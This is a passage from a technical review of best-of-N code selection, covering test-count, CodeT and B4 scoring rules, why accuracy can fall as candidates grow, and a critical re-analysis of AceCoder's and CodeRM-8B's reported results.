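The error bound is very loose. At 100 tests and $\mu = 0.25$, it limits the chance that the correct program fails to win to 46%, while the actual chance is about one in six million. It takes 590 tests to bring the bound below 1%, but only 25 to bring the actual error below 1%. Some of the slack comes from the proof, which allows each test's deviation from the average to lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The deviations actually span an interval of width 2, and with that width the same inequality gives $e^{-\mu^2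 m/2}$, or an error of at most 4.4% at 100 tests. The rest comes from ties, since the two programs get the same result on 69% of the tests and the lead therefore fluctuates much less than the inequality allows for. The theorem is useful for the sign condition, but it's a poor guide to how many tests to write.

Wang and colleagues also measured the two error rates using a 14-billion-parameter model. After training with a reward that only checked whether tests accept correct programs, $p_{01}$ was 42.2% and $p_{00}$ was 14.7%. Training with a reward derived from $\mu$ lowered them to 36.5% and 9.1%. At these rates, counting needs 20% of the tests to be correct after training with the first reward and 13% after training with the second. Before this training, 72.8% of the tests written by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct were correct on MBPP, but only 20.7% were correct on problems from the contest site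 Codeforces. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the Codeforces figure was 7.2%.

On Codeforces, choosing among 16 programs with 16 tests raised the smaller model's accuracy from 6.7% to 9.1%, even though its tests, with similar error rates, should have favored wrong programs. The likely explanation is that test accuracy varies a great deal between problems, which an average value of $\mu$ does not show, and counting can help on the few problems where the tests are good.

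### Errors that coincide

The theorem assumes that the tests are independent draws with the same three probabilities. But, as with training labels, a misread problem statement makes many tests incorrect at once, and if the same model wrote the programs, some of them will pass those incorrect tests.

Suppose that on 90% of problems, 75% of the tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 60% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones. Then $\mu$ is 0.275. On the other 10%, the model misreads the problem, only 25% of the tests are correct, and a wrong program with the same misreading passes 80% of the incorrect tests instead of 10%, so $\mu$ is −0.5. As tests are added, accuracy levels off at 90%, because on the misread problems more tests make the wrong program more likely to be selected. Putting the average $\mu$ over all problems, about 0.20, into the theorem would wrongly predict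 near-certain success.

There is some direct evidence that errors in code carry over into tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models write ten programs for each task in three benchmarks. For each task they kept the incorrect program that failed the fewest reference tests, excluding any that failed more than half. Tests generated after the faulty code detected about 14% of these faults, compared with 25% for tests generated from the task description alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) also reports that generated tests pass incorrect code more often when the prompt contains that code.

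Best-of-N pipelines can avoid this problem by generating tests from the problem statement alone, so that the code can't influence them. But a model may still misread the statement both when it writes the code and when it writes the tests. Even the 25% detection rate is low, but Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose faults that are hard to expose, so ordinary gaps in test coverage may explain much of the low rate.

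Data in *B4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind CodeT) allow a rough check on how badly independence fails. Based on measurements of CodeGen, an older code model, on HumanEval, the paper took 20% of programs and 30% of tests to be correct, with $p_{01}$ at 40% and $p_{00}$ at 10%, which makes $\mu$ 0.11. If every problem had these rates and all errors were independent, test-count selection with 100 programs and 100 tests would find a correct program roughly three times in four. On the HumanEval problems for which CodeGen wrote both correct and wrong programs, test-count selection succeeded 28.6% of the time, which is worse than the 32.5% from picking at random. Differences between problems could explain part of this gap and shared errors the rest, but the averages do not show how much each contributes.

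The assumption about correct programs is also doubtful. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) examined 1,345 execution tables with 16 programs each. In 156 of them, at least two programs that passed the available hidden tests got different results on the generated tests. Under CURE's model, correct programs could not differ in this way. But each table had only one to eight hidden tests, so some of these programs probably have undetected bugs.

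### Rules that use agreement between programs

Test-count selection, or MaxPass, scores each program separately by how many tests it passes. CodeT and B4 also use agreement between programs, since correct programs should behave alike. Chen and colleagues illustrate all three rules with four programs for adding two numbers and several tests, two of which (tests 4 and 5) are wrong.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | MaxPass | CodeT | B4 |
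|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 | 6 | $1.20\times10^{-12}$ |
| P2 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 | 6 | $1.20\times10^{-12}$ |
| P3 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 | 4 | $1.15\times10^{-13}$ |
| P4 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail | 2 | 2 | $1.24\times10^{-15}$ |

MaxPass selects P3, which passes four tests. CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. P1 and P2 form a group with a score of 2 × 3 = 6, which is higher than P3's score of 1 × 4 = 4.

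B4 takes each group in turn and supposes that its programs are the correct ones and that the tests they pass are the correct tests. It then asks how probable the whole table would be. With $N$ programs and $M$ tests, the score is a product of four Beta functions (a standard integral, written $B$):

$$B(n_1{+}1,\,e_1{-}n_1{+}1)\; B(n_0{+}1,\,e_0{-}n_0{+}\beta)\; B(n_x{+}\alpha,\,N{-}n_x{+}1)\; B(n_y{+}\alpha,\,M{-}n_y{+}1).$$

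Here $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of programs and tests assumed to be correct. The programs outside the group have $e_1$ results on the tests assumed correct, of which $n_1$ are passes, and $e_0$ results on the tests assumed incorrect, of which $n_0$ are passes. A large $\beta$ encodes the belief that incorrect programs rarely pass incorrect tests, and a large $\alpha$ favors large groups. The table uses $\alpha = \beta = 10$.

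For P1 and P2, the counts are $n_1 = 3$ of 6, $n_0 = 3$ of 4, $n_x = 2$ and $n_y = 3$. This group wins largely because its programs agree, which leaves fewer results to chance. If P1 and P2 are correct, their results follow from which tests are correct, and only the ten results of P3 and P4 depend on chance. If P3 is correct instead, fifteen results depend on chance, including the exact match between P1 and P2.

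Agreement helps only if wrong programs tend to disagree with each other. If a fifth program makes the same mistake as P3 and so passes the same four tests, CodeT gives the wrong pair a score of 2 × 4 = 8 and selects it. B4 also selects the wrong pair, by a factor of about 38.

Chen and colleagues prove a related result for CodeT when the number of tests stays fixed and the number of programs grows. CodeT's choice then depends on each group's share of all programs multiplied by the number of tests the group passes. If 20% of programs are correct and pass six tests, the product is 1.2. A wrong group with 15% of the programs and nine passed tests has a product of 1.35, so with enough samples CodeT will almost always prefer it to the correct group. If the correct group has the larger product, more samples make CodeT prefer the correct group more reliably.

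On the CodeGen problems where MaxPass scored 28.6%, CodeT scored 51.5% and B4 scored between 56.8% and 58.0%, depending on its settings. B4's advantage over MaxPass may not carry over to stronger models. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) compares B4 with a smoothed version of MaxPass, using Qwen3-235B and ten rounds of generation. Smoothed MaxPass scored higher on the hard subset of BigCodeBench (35.4% to 33.2%) and on a quantum programming benchmark (63.2% to 60.6%), and the two were nearly level on LeetCode problems. Better tests would produce this pattern, since counting needs less correction when $\mu$ is well above zero, but the experiments also differ in the number of samples.

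No rule is best at every combination of error rates, and the rates change when the models change. *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a fixed rule becomes miscalibrated as a model learns to write programs and tests, and readjusted B4's settings during training with as few as ten labeled problems.

Calculating more exactly from the same table seems to help very little. B4 treats all the programs in a group as correct or incorrect together, although its own model allows some to be correct while others are not. Cai worked out the exact probability that each program is correct and compared the resulting choices with B4's. At the standard settings, the choices were the same in all 4,035 comparisons on the 1,345 tables. Across a grid of 80 settings that includes the standard ones, they differed in 85 of 107,600 comparisons, and the exact calculation improved the expected result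 in four of those and worsened it in five. In 774 of the tables, no program passed the available hidden tests, so no method of choosing could have found one that did.

### Why accuracy can fall as N grows

Increasing the number of candidates raises the oracle score, because at least one candidate is more likely to be correct, but it also raises the chance that a wrong program gets a very high score. That risk exists with any imperfect scorer, including a reward model that runs no tests.

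Consider a problem for which 10% of candidates are correct. The scorer ranks every correct program above almost every wrong one, but 1% of the wrong programs fool it completely and score higher than any correct program. These make up 0.9% of all candidates. Best-of-N selection succeeds if the sample contains at least one correct program and none that fools the scorer, so its accuracy is

$$(1 - 0.009)^N - (1 - 0.009 - 0.1)^N.$$

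| N | Oracle score | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 39.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 59.8% |
| 25 | 92.8% | 74.2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 2.7% |

Accuracy peaks at about 24 candidates and then falls sharply, even though this scorer has an AUC of 0.99. That AUC means a random correct program outscores a random wrong one 99% of the time. AUC averages over all such pairs, but when N is large, selection depends only on the highest-scoring candidates.

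When a test is wrong, choosing the program that passes the most tests eventually becomes less accurate as candidates are added, because only a wrong program can pass every test. Suppose that one of ten tests is wrong, that 20% of candidates are correct, and that a wrong program has a 60% chance of passing each correct test and a 10% chance of passing the wrong one. Every correct program passes nine tests, and about one wrong program in a thousand passes all ten. Selection accuracy reaches 92% at 25 candidates, then drops to 87% at 100 and 42% at 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, with the tests fixed, the probability that every wrong program passes fewer tests than the correct ones falls to zero as the number of wrong programs grows. Writing more tests along with more programs counteracts this if $\mu$ is positive and the errors are independent.

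The concern dates back to at least 2022, when Gao and colleagues analyzed how optimizing against an imperfect reward model can degrade true performance, work cited in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). Formal treatments of best-of-N selection are more recent. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a result showing that average reward may fail to improve with N when the policy model rarely produces good answers, even if the scorer's average error is bounded.

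More samples do not always lower accuracy. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that as N grows, accuracy on a problem approaches the share of correct programs among those with the highest possible scores. If the scores of correct and wrong programs follow bell curves of equal width, and the curve for correct programs is centered higher, that share approaches 100% and more samples always help. If the curve for wrong programs is wider, the share approaches zero. Average scores cannot distinguish these cases, and the extreme scores that could are rare in small samples.

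### Accepting or rejecting each program

Some systems accept or reject each program and submit any accepted one, for example one that passes all the tests. Here accuracy on a given problem levels off instead of falling. Let $p$ be the share of correct candidates, $\tau$ the probability that the check accepts a correct one, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Iyengar derives the success rate

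$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad a = \tau p, \quad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

The second factor is the chance that the check accepts at least one program, and the ratio $a/s$ is the share of accepted programs that are correct. With $p = 0.1$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, accuracy is 51% at N = 10 and cannot exceed 67% however large N gets, even though the oracle score approaches 100% as N grows.

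Two years earlier, Stroebl and colleagues had concluded from this ceiling that no amount of resampling lets a weak model catch up with a strong one if the weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than the strong model's single attempts. They tested this by accepting programs that passed HumanEval's original tests and then checking them against the much larger HumanEval+ suite. Several weaker models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

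Stroebl and colleagues also considered the case where a wrong program that passes the tests is worse than no program. With the harm set at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. This is because easy problems yield a correct program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Humans wrote all of these tests, and the tests rejected no correct programs. Stroebl and colleagues leave model-written tests as an open question and suggest that such tests could make matters worse.

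Iyengar repeated part of this work with 17 models and found what looks like the opposite pattern. HumanEval's tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 85%, with these acceptance rates for their wrong programs. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes fewer mistakes even though they are harder to catch. In test-count selection, $p_{01}$ therefore tends to rise as the policy model improves, so error rates measured on one model's programs may not hold for a stronger model's.

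Reward models showed a milder version of the problem in Iyengar's mathematics data. Under 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often when they came from the stronger of two models. When the threshold was set separately for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true of only 9 of 19. The stronger model's answers had received higher scores whether right or wrong. Such a shift is harmless in best-of-N selection among one model's candidates.

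## Best-of-N results for trained reward models

AceCoder reports the fullest best-of-N results for reward models trained on synthetic tests. Zeng and colleagues sampled programs from three policy models at temperature 1.0, with a cutoff that excluded very unlikely tokens. A reward model, either AceCodeRM-7B or AceCodeRM-32B, then chose among 16, 32 or 64 candidates per problem.

Each setting has nine reported scores from four benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP provide two each, one with the original tests and one with the stricter "plus" tests. LiveCodeBench version 4 provides one. BigCodeBench provides four, because the full set and the Hard subset are each presented both as function headers to complete and as plain-language instructions. The table gives the average of the nine scores, in percent of problems solved.

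| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 22.4 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Greedy | 24.8 | 40.9 | 55.2 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, N = 16 | 36.6 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, N = 32 | 37.8 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, N = 64 | 38.6 | 49.3 | 57.8 |
| AceCodeRM-32B, N = 16 | 37.8 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| AceCodeRM-32B, N = 32 | 40.6 | 49.6 | 59.6 |
| AceCodeRM-32B, N = 64 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 59.2 |
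| Oracle, N = 64 | 60.3 | 72.3 | 78.9 |

Selection beats greedy decoding in all 18 combinations, by 2.4 to 16.9 points. The averages count some problems several times, since HumanEval and HumanEval+ contain the same problems and BigCodeBench supplies four of the nine scores. Counting each source once, with the stricter tests and the full BigCodeBench, makes little difference. The gain of AceCodeRM-7B at N = 64 rises from 8.4 to 9.2 points for Llama and stays at 2.6 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

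### The printed gains

Zeng and colleagues report gains under each block of results that are higher than a user could expect, because they use the best-scoring N for each benchmark separately. A user would have to choose N before seeing the hidden tests.

Another problem is that the rows for the 32B model show the best score from either reward model. The printed gain of 9.5 points for Llama on MBPP+ came from the 7B model at N = 16. With the 32B model, the gain was at most 5.8 points, and it was 4.2 at N = 64.

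For the 32B reward model, Zeng and colleagues report average gains in the text of 10.7 points for Llama and 4.7 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which are the means of the nine printed gains. For the 7B model, they report 8.4 and 2.6, which come from the table's column of averages. Comparing 10.7 with 8.4 would suggest that the larger reward model adds 2.3 points for Llama. The like-for-like difference is 0.6, because the table's column gives the 32B model averages of 9.0 for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

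In the abstract of the published paper, Zeng and colleagues make a similar slip. They credit best-of-32 sampling with gains of about 10 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen2.5-Coder, but with the 32B reward model the gains over greedy decoding are 8.7 and 4.4 points. Zeng and colleagues also put the 7-billion-parameter policy model on par with the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2.5. Their averages are nearly equal, at 59.6 and 59.5, but the smaller model had 32 attempts and a 32B reward model to choose among them, while DeepSeek-V2.5 had a single attempt.

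None of this changes the sign of the result, but it is why the calculations below use the averages at a fixed N.

### How much of the available gap the reward model recovers

To compare gains across policy models with different amounts of room to improve, researchers usually divide the gain by the room available:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{floor}}{\text{oracle} - \text{floor}}.$$

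Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, use this ratio to study video models and ask researchers to state which floor they use. If the floor is the average sample, a random pick scores 0% and a perfect selector scores 100%. If the floor is greedy decoding, a score of 0% means that selection did no better than generating one program greedily. The shares for AceCodeRM-7B at N = 64 follow, along with the share for a random pick when greedy decoding is the floor.

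| Policy model | Share above average sample | Share above greedy | Random pick, greedy floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 39% | −7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 27% | −14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 24% | 11% | −18% |

The choice of floor hardly matters for Mistral, but for Qwen2.5-Coder, measuring from greedy decoding instead of the average sample cuts the share of the gap recovered from 24% to 11%. Qwen2.5-Coder's selected programs beat a random pick by 6.8 points, but 4.2 of those points only make up for the accuracy lost by sampling instead of decoding greedily. The reward model seems moderately useful when compared with the average sample, but its gain over greedy decoding seems too small to justify generating 64 times as much. The 32B model does better with either floor, recovering 51%, 37% and 29% of the gap above the average sample and 48%, 28% and 17% above greedy.

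Jiang and colleagues prefer to use the candidates' average score as the floor for judging a scorer, because it separates ranking ability from the number of candidates. That seems right for comparing reward models, but the greedy floor is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use one. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the greedy floor in a benchmark of language models that judge answers to math, coding and instruction-following tasks. Each candidate set contains the greedy answer and nine samples. On average, a random pick scored −19%, the best conventional reward model 11%, and the best judge 18%. No judge reliably improved on greedy decoding for code.

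These shares are not grader accuracies. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly flipped a perfect grader's verdicts on 32 answers to each of 512 school math questions. A random pick was right 20.9% of the time, and the perfect grader's pick was right 77.2% of the time. With 10% of verdicts flipped, the grader was still right nine times out of ten, but its picks were right only 53.1% of the time, which recovers 57% of the gap between random and perfect selection. Flipping 30% reduced the result to 28.7%, or 14% of the gap. These figures can't be converted into an error rate for AceCodeRM, because the candidates, the tasks and the kind of error all differ.

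### Why a strong policy model gains less

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out what selection gains on a single problem. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a candidate is correct and $A$ the scorer's AUC on that problem's candidates. Their formula for the gain of best-of-2 over one sample simplifies to

$$\pi(1-\pi)(2A-1).$$

With an AUC of 0.8, selection gains 15 points when half the candidates are correct, 5.4 points when 90% are, and 0.6 points when 99% are. The gain is zero when the policy model always succeeds or always fails, because selection can only help on problems with both correct and incorrect candidates. A strong model has few such problems on an easy benchmark.

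Reward-model selection helps Qwen2.5-Coder least on HumanEval+. Greedy decoding solves 86.0% of the problems, while selection with AceCodeRM-7B solves 82.9%, 86.0% and 85.4% at N = 16, 32 and 64. The result at N = 64 is 140 of 164 problems, one fewer than greedy decoding solves. Selection with AceCodeRM-32B beats greedy decoding by at most one problem.

At N = 64, the reward model selects programs about equally well on both benchmarks, recovering 34% of the gap between the average sample and the oracle on HumanEval+ and 32% on LiveCodeBench. It beats greedy decoding by 5.9 points on LiveCodeBench but not on HumanEval+, because greedy decoding alone covers 38% of the gap on HumanEval+ and only 9% on LiveCodeBench.

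Smaller gaps explain only part of why stronger models gain less. From Mistral to Qwen2.5-Coder, the average gap between a random pick and the oracle shrinks by 26%, but the points recovered shrink by 58%, so the reward model also recovers a smaller share of the gap. A likely reason is that strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that read an answer and judge whether it is correct. One 72-billion-parameter judge rejected 68% of the wrong math answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. The experiments covered math, knowledge and language reasoning rather than code, but Iyengar's data on HumanEval's tests, discussed above, suggest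 the same for code. *ToolRM* (2025) also finds smaller gains for stronger models on calls to software tools, where best-of-32 selection added 6.8 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.1 for one with 32 billion.

Zeng and colleagues say that gains are larger on benchmarks with a wider gap between greedy decoding and the oracle, but their data support this only in part. Across the nine scores, the correlation between that gap and the gain from AceCodeRM-7B at N = 64 is 0.80 for Mistral, 0.47 for Qwen2.5-Coder and −0.20 for Llama. Llama has a gap of 35 points on the instruction version of BigCodeBench-Hard but gains nothing there, while on LiveCodeBench it has a gap of 23 points and gains 9.6. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for questions about videos, with the gap measured from majority voting. Scores rose by 9.4 points on one benchmark with a gap of about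 11 points, and fell by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant, on another with a gap of about 14. A wide gap makes a gain possible, but whether the scorer achieves it depends on the kind of mistakes in the pool.

### Where more candidates stop helping

Going from 16 to 64 candidates quadruples the compute needed for generation. With AceCodeRM-7B, it adds 2.0 points for Mistral, 1.6 for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-Coder. With the 32B reward model, Qwen2.5-Coder's score peaks at N = 32 and then falls by 0.4 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the strongest policy model, 16 candidates give nearly all of the benefit, even though its score remains far below the oracle's.

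On MBPP+, AceCodeRM-7B's scores are lower at N = 64 than at N = 16 for all three policy models, falling from 52.4% to 51.6% for Mistral, from 64.3% to 61.9% for Llama and from 74.9% to 73.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Llama's drop amounts to nine of 378 problems. Any one of these declines could be chance. Three in the same direction more strongly suggest a real effect, but the 32B reward model shows a decline only for Llama.

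Dorner and colleagues give the exact condition for such a decline on a single problem. Imagine a score threshold that a share $F$ of the wrong candidates exceed, and let $T(F)$ be the share of correct candidates that exceed it. Plotting $T$ against $F$ gives the ROC curve, and the AUC is the area under it. A random candidate scores below the threshold with probability

$$\psi(F) = (1-\pi)(1-F) + \pi\,(1-T(F)),$$

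and the accuracy of best-of-N selection for $N \ge 2$ is

$$1 - (1-\pi)\,N\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF.$$

The integral adds up the chance that a wrong candidate beats the other $N-1$, over all the scores it could have. For a perfect scorer, $T(F) = 1$ and the formula reduces to the oracle score, $1-(1-\pi)^N$. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a program with a higher score is always more likely to be correct, accuracy never falls as $N$ grows. So if the MBPP+ declines are real, wrong programs must get a disproportionate share of the very highest scores on some problems. Earlier examples of large $N$ doing harm had the same cause.

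Results at small N are poor predictors of results at large N, because the highest scores, which decide the outcome at large N, have little effect with two or three candidates. Dorner and colleagues prove that scorers with almost the same accuracy up to any chosen N can end up with accuracies anywhere between 0% and 100% as N increases further. In one of their experiments, several scorers gave nearly identical results on a math question up to N = 3 and then diverged.

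Iyengar gives a bound for systems that accept or reject each candidate: wrongly accepted programs lower the success rate by at most N times the average probability of accepting a wrong one. If that probability is 0.5%, the loss is at most 4 percentage points with eight candidates and 32 with 64. A flawed scorer could therefore look almost perfect in a test with eight candidates.

### General reward models and the choice of base model

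Zeng and colleagues also compared AceCodeRM-7B with three general reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a test of whether a model prefers the better of two responses. Each model chose among 16 programs generated by Llama. AceCodeRM-7B averaged 47.7%, followed by Skywork-Gemma-27B at 42.5%, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B at 41.1% and InternLM2-RM-8B at 37.3%. Greedy decoding scored 40.9%, so selecting with Skywork-Gemma-27B raised the score by only 1.6 points, and selecting with InternLM2-RM-8B lowered it by 3.6.

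The size of AceCodeRM-7B's lead over Skywork-Gemma-27B is uncertain because the reward models may not have chosen from the same programs. The table for this comparison lists the average accuracy of Llama's samples as 30.6%, while the main table lists 36.4%. On HumanEval+, the two values are 42.2% and 54.9%. The number of candidates does not affect the expected accuracy of a random pick, so the two averages probably come from different sets of programs. Yet AceCodeRM-7B's scores are the same in both tables. If AceCodeRM-7B chose from the stronger set and its rivals from the weaker one, it improved on its average candidate by 11.3 points and Skywork-Gemma-27B improved on its own by 11.9. If all four reward models chose from the same programs, the lead of 5.2 points stands. The published results do not show which is the case.

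A later comparison by Zhu and colleagues reverses the order. With eight candidates sampled at temperature 0.6, AceCodeRM-7B averaged 40.48% over four benchmarks, slightly behind the general model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 41.17%. That model is newer than the ones Zeng and colleagues tested, so the two papers' results are compatible, but the later result shows that a general reward model is no longer easy to beat on code.

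CodeScaler starts from this same Skywork model, so the difference between their scores estimates the gain from training on code. Zhu and colleagues report CodeScaler's average as 42.88% in one table and 44.15% in another, so the estimated gain is 1.7 or 3.0 points. On a translation of HumanEval into five programming languages, CodeScaler's lead over the Skywork model ranged from zero in JavaScript to 1.9 points in Java.

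The base model mattered more in AceCoder. Zeng and colleagues trained one version of their reward model on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and another on Llama-3.1-8B, then used each version to select from 16 candidates. They measured the gains over greedy decoding and over the average sample.

| Base of the reward model | Llama candidates | Qwen2.5-Coder candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 (+0.7, +5.2) | 54.0 (−1.2, +3.0) |
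| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.7 (+6.8, +11.3) | 57.6 (+2.4, +6.6) |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger amount of code in Qwen2.5-Coder's training. The comparison may not isolate the base model, because by their stated rule each reward model's training programs also come from its own base. In the table, each version gains about 58% as much over the average sample with Qwen2.5-Coder's candidates as with Llama's. This helps rule out one explanation for the small gains on Qwen2.5-Coder's programs, that a reward model built on the same network misses the same errors. If that were the main cause, the Llama-based version should do relatively well on those programs.

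The AceCoder comparison leaves out one baseline, which is to have the reward model's base model write the program. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solves 55.2% of problems with one greedy attempt, while AceCodeRM-7B reaches at most 49.3% when selecting from 64 programs by Llama. Anyone who can run the reward model can probably run its base model too, and would get better results with far less compute. The same holds at the larger size, where Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scores 62.6% in a single attempt, above every best-of-N average in the experiment. The large gains for Mistral and Llama are evidence that the reward model can recognize good code, but they don't justify deploying it with those models. The relevant result for deployment is the 2.6 points that AceCodeRM-7B adds to a policy model of its own size and family.

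*Selecting or Solving?* includes this check in its method by subtracting what the scoring model can solve on its own from what it achieves as a selector. The remainder shrinks as the model's own accuracy rises, so a large remainder can mean that the model is a weak solver rather than a strong selector.

### What to report beside a best-of-N score

A best-of-N score depends on the reward model, the candidates and the hidden tests. The policy model and sampling temperature determine how often the candidates are correct and how much they vary. A higher temperature usually lowers the average sample's score, which can make a selector's gain over that average look larger, but it doesn't change the greedy decoding score. AceCoder samples at a temperature of 1.0 and CodeScaler at 0.6, which is another reason not to compare their scores directly.

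N affects both a selector's accuracy and the highest accuracy it could reach. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports that on LiveCodeBench v6, with candidates from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a recent reasoning model, a random pick solves 66.2% of problems, while a perfect selector would solve 81.1% with eight candidates and 86.3% with 64. A previously published selector reached 73.7% with 64 candidates, which closes 37% of the gap between random and perfect selection. The same score with eight candidates would have closed 50%. These figures also show that selectors still have room to improve with newer policy models on harder problems. *Beyond the Verdict* generated new candidates for its own method because the originals were not available, and checked that random picks from them reproduced the published accuracy. That check takes almost no extra work and would have exposed the mismatch in AceCoder's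 averages.

The measured gain from a reward model can depend as much on the hidden tests as on the candidates. At N = 64, AceCodeRM-7B improves Qwen2.5-Coder's score on MBPP by 4.8 points with the original tests, but by 2.4 points on the same exercises with stricter tests that catch more bugs.

Selection cannot change the result on problems where all candidates succeed or all fail, so it also helps to report results on the mixed problems alone. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) does this and splits the mixed problems by whether correct answers are in the majority. On 472 mixed math questions, a random pick was right about 85% of the time when correct answers were in the majority and 22% when they were not. A scorer that favors typical answers can do well on the first group and badly on the second, and a single average would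 hide the difference.

Such results can usefully be compared with those of a rule that ignores the content of the answers. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 scorers, one of them a simple rule based on length, on five benchmarks that include MBPP+. For each question, the scorer chose among 32 answers, some correct and some incorrect. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark, the scorer did worse than always submitting the answer in the same position, such as the seventeenth. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the position was picked in hindsight as the best one and so benefits from luck, but a scorer that cannot beat it has not shown much skill.

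AUC and calibration error describe a scorer more fully than its top choice does, although with Bradley-Terry scores, AUC should compare only candidates for the same problem. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports both alongside best-of-N accuracy, and measures calibration again on the selected answers alone. The second measurement matters because users see only the selected answers, and choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to favor answers whose scores are too high.

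Zhu and colleagues report that CodeScaler had an AUC of 0.879 and that its top choice was correct 79.8% of the time. Both figures come from programs written during the same kind of reinforcement learning run that supplied its training pairs, so they may be optimistic. The 79.8% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of those programs were correct, since it would be impressive if the share were 40% but unremarkable if it were 75%.

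Benchmarks in which a reward model chooses between two responses need less compute than best-of-N experiments, and they predict the results fairly well. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models by best-of-16 selection on seven sets of tasks, including HumanEval+, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the average result. All the candidates came from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the reward models might rank differently with another policy model. *Aletheia* also found that its best-of-N trends agreed with two pairwise benchmarks.

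Scores on RM-Bench, a pairwise benchmark covering chat, math, code and safety, predict best-of-N results less reliably when the choice is between particular models. In Zhu and colleagues' results, the 4-billion-parameter version of CodeScaler scores higher than the Skywork model on RM-Bench (82.86 versus 81.46) but lower in best-of-8 selection on code (39.82% versus 41.17%). AceCodeRM-7B has the lowest RM-Bench score of the five models they compare, at 72.20, but selects better programs than the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of CodeScaler.

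## Selecting programs by running generated tests

Test-count selection can only be as good as the generated tests, so several groups have trained models specifically to write them.

### How CodeRM-8B learned to write tests

CodeRM-8B generates tests, but its name has led other researchers to mistake it for a scorer. *CVeDRL*, a later paper by Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes CodeRM-8B in an appendix as a model that scores each candidate, though the main text correctly treats it as a test generator.

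Ma and colleagues built its training data from two public collections of programming problems with known solutions. They used Llama3.1-70B to discard problems that are hard to test, such as those involving randomness or the current time, and to write many test suites for the rest. They then processed each suite in three steps.

1. The known solution ran on the suite. If it failed, the suite was wrong.
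2. Llama3.1-70B received the results of that run and corrected the expected outputs. Without this step, hard problems yielded very few correct suites.
3. A weaker model wrote incorrect solutions, and the pipeline dropped suites that accepted them.

In the earlier example of finding the second-largest distinct number, the first step would catch the wrong test on [9, 9, 6, 3], and the second would correct its expected output from 9 to 6. The third would drop a suite containing only the test on [3, 1, 2], because all three candidates pass it. The first step is more reliable than AceCoder's filter, whose reference program may be wrong.

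Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B to write the surviving suites when given a problem and its solution. On MBPP+, tests from Llama3.1-8B before fine-tuning selected a correct program for 63.3% of problems. Fine-tuning raised this to 65.0% without the third step and 66.3% with it.

One weakness of this design is that the prompt contains a program as well as the problem. That program was always correct in training, but at selection time it is a candidate that may be wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests based on faulty code tend to miss its faults.

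### More suites per problem

Before training CodeRM-8B, Ma and colleagues measured how much the number of tests affects selection. For each problem in HumanEval+, one model generated 200 candidate programs and another generated 100 test suites. A program passed a suite only if it passed every test in it, and they selected the program that passed the most suites. They resampled from these pools to estimate the result for smaller numbers of programs and suites.

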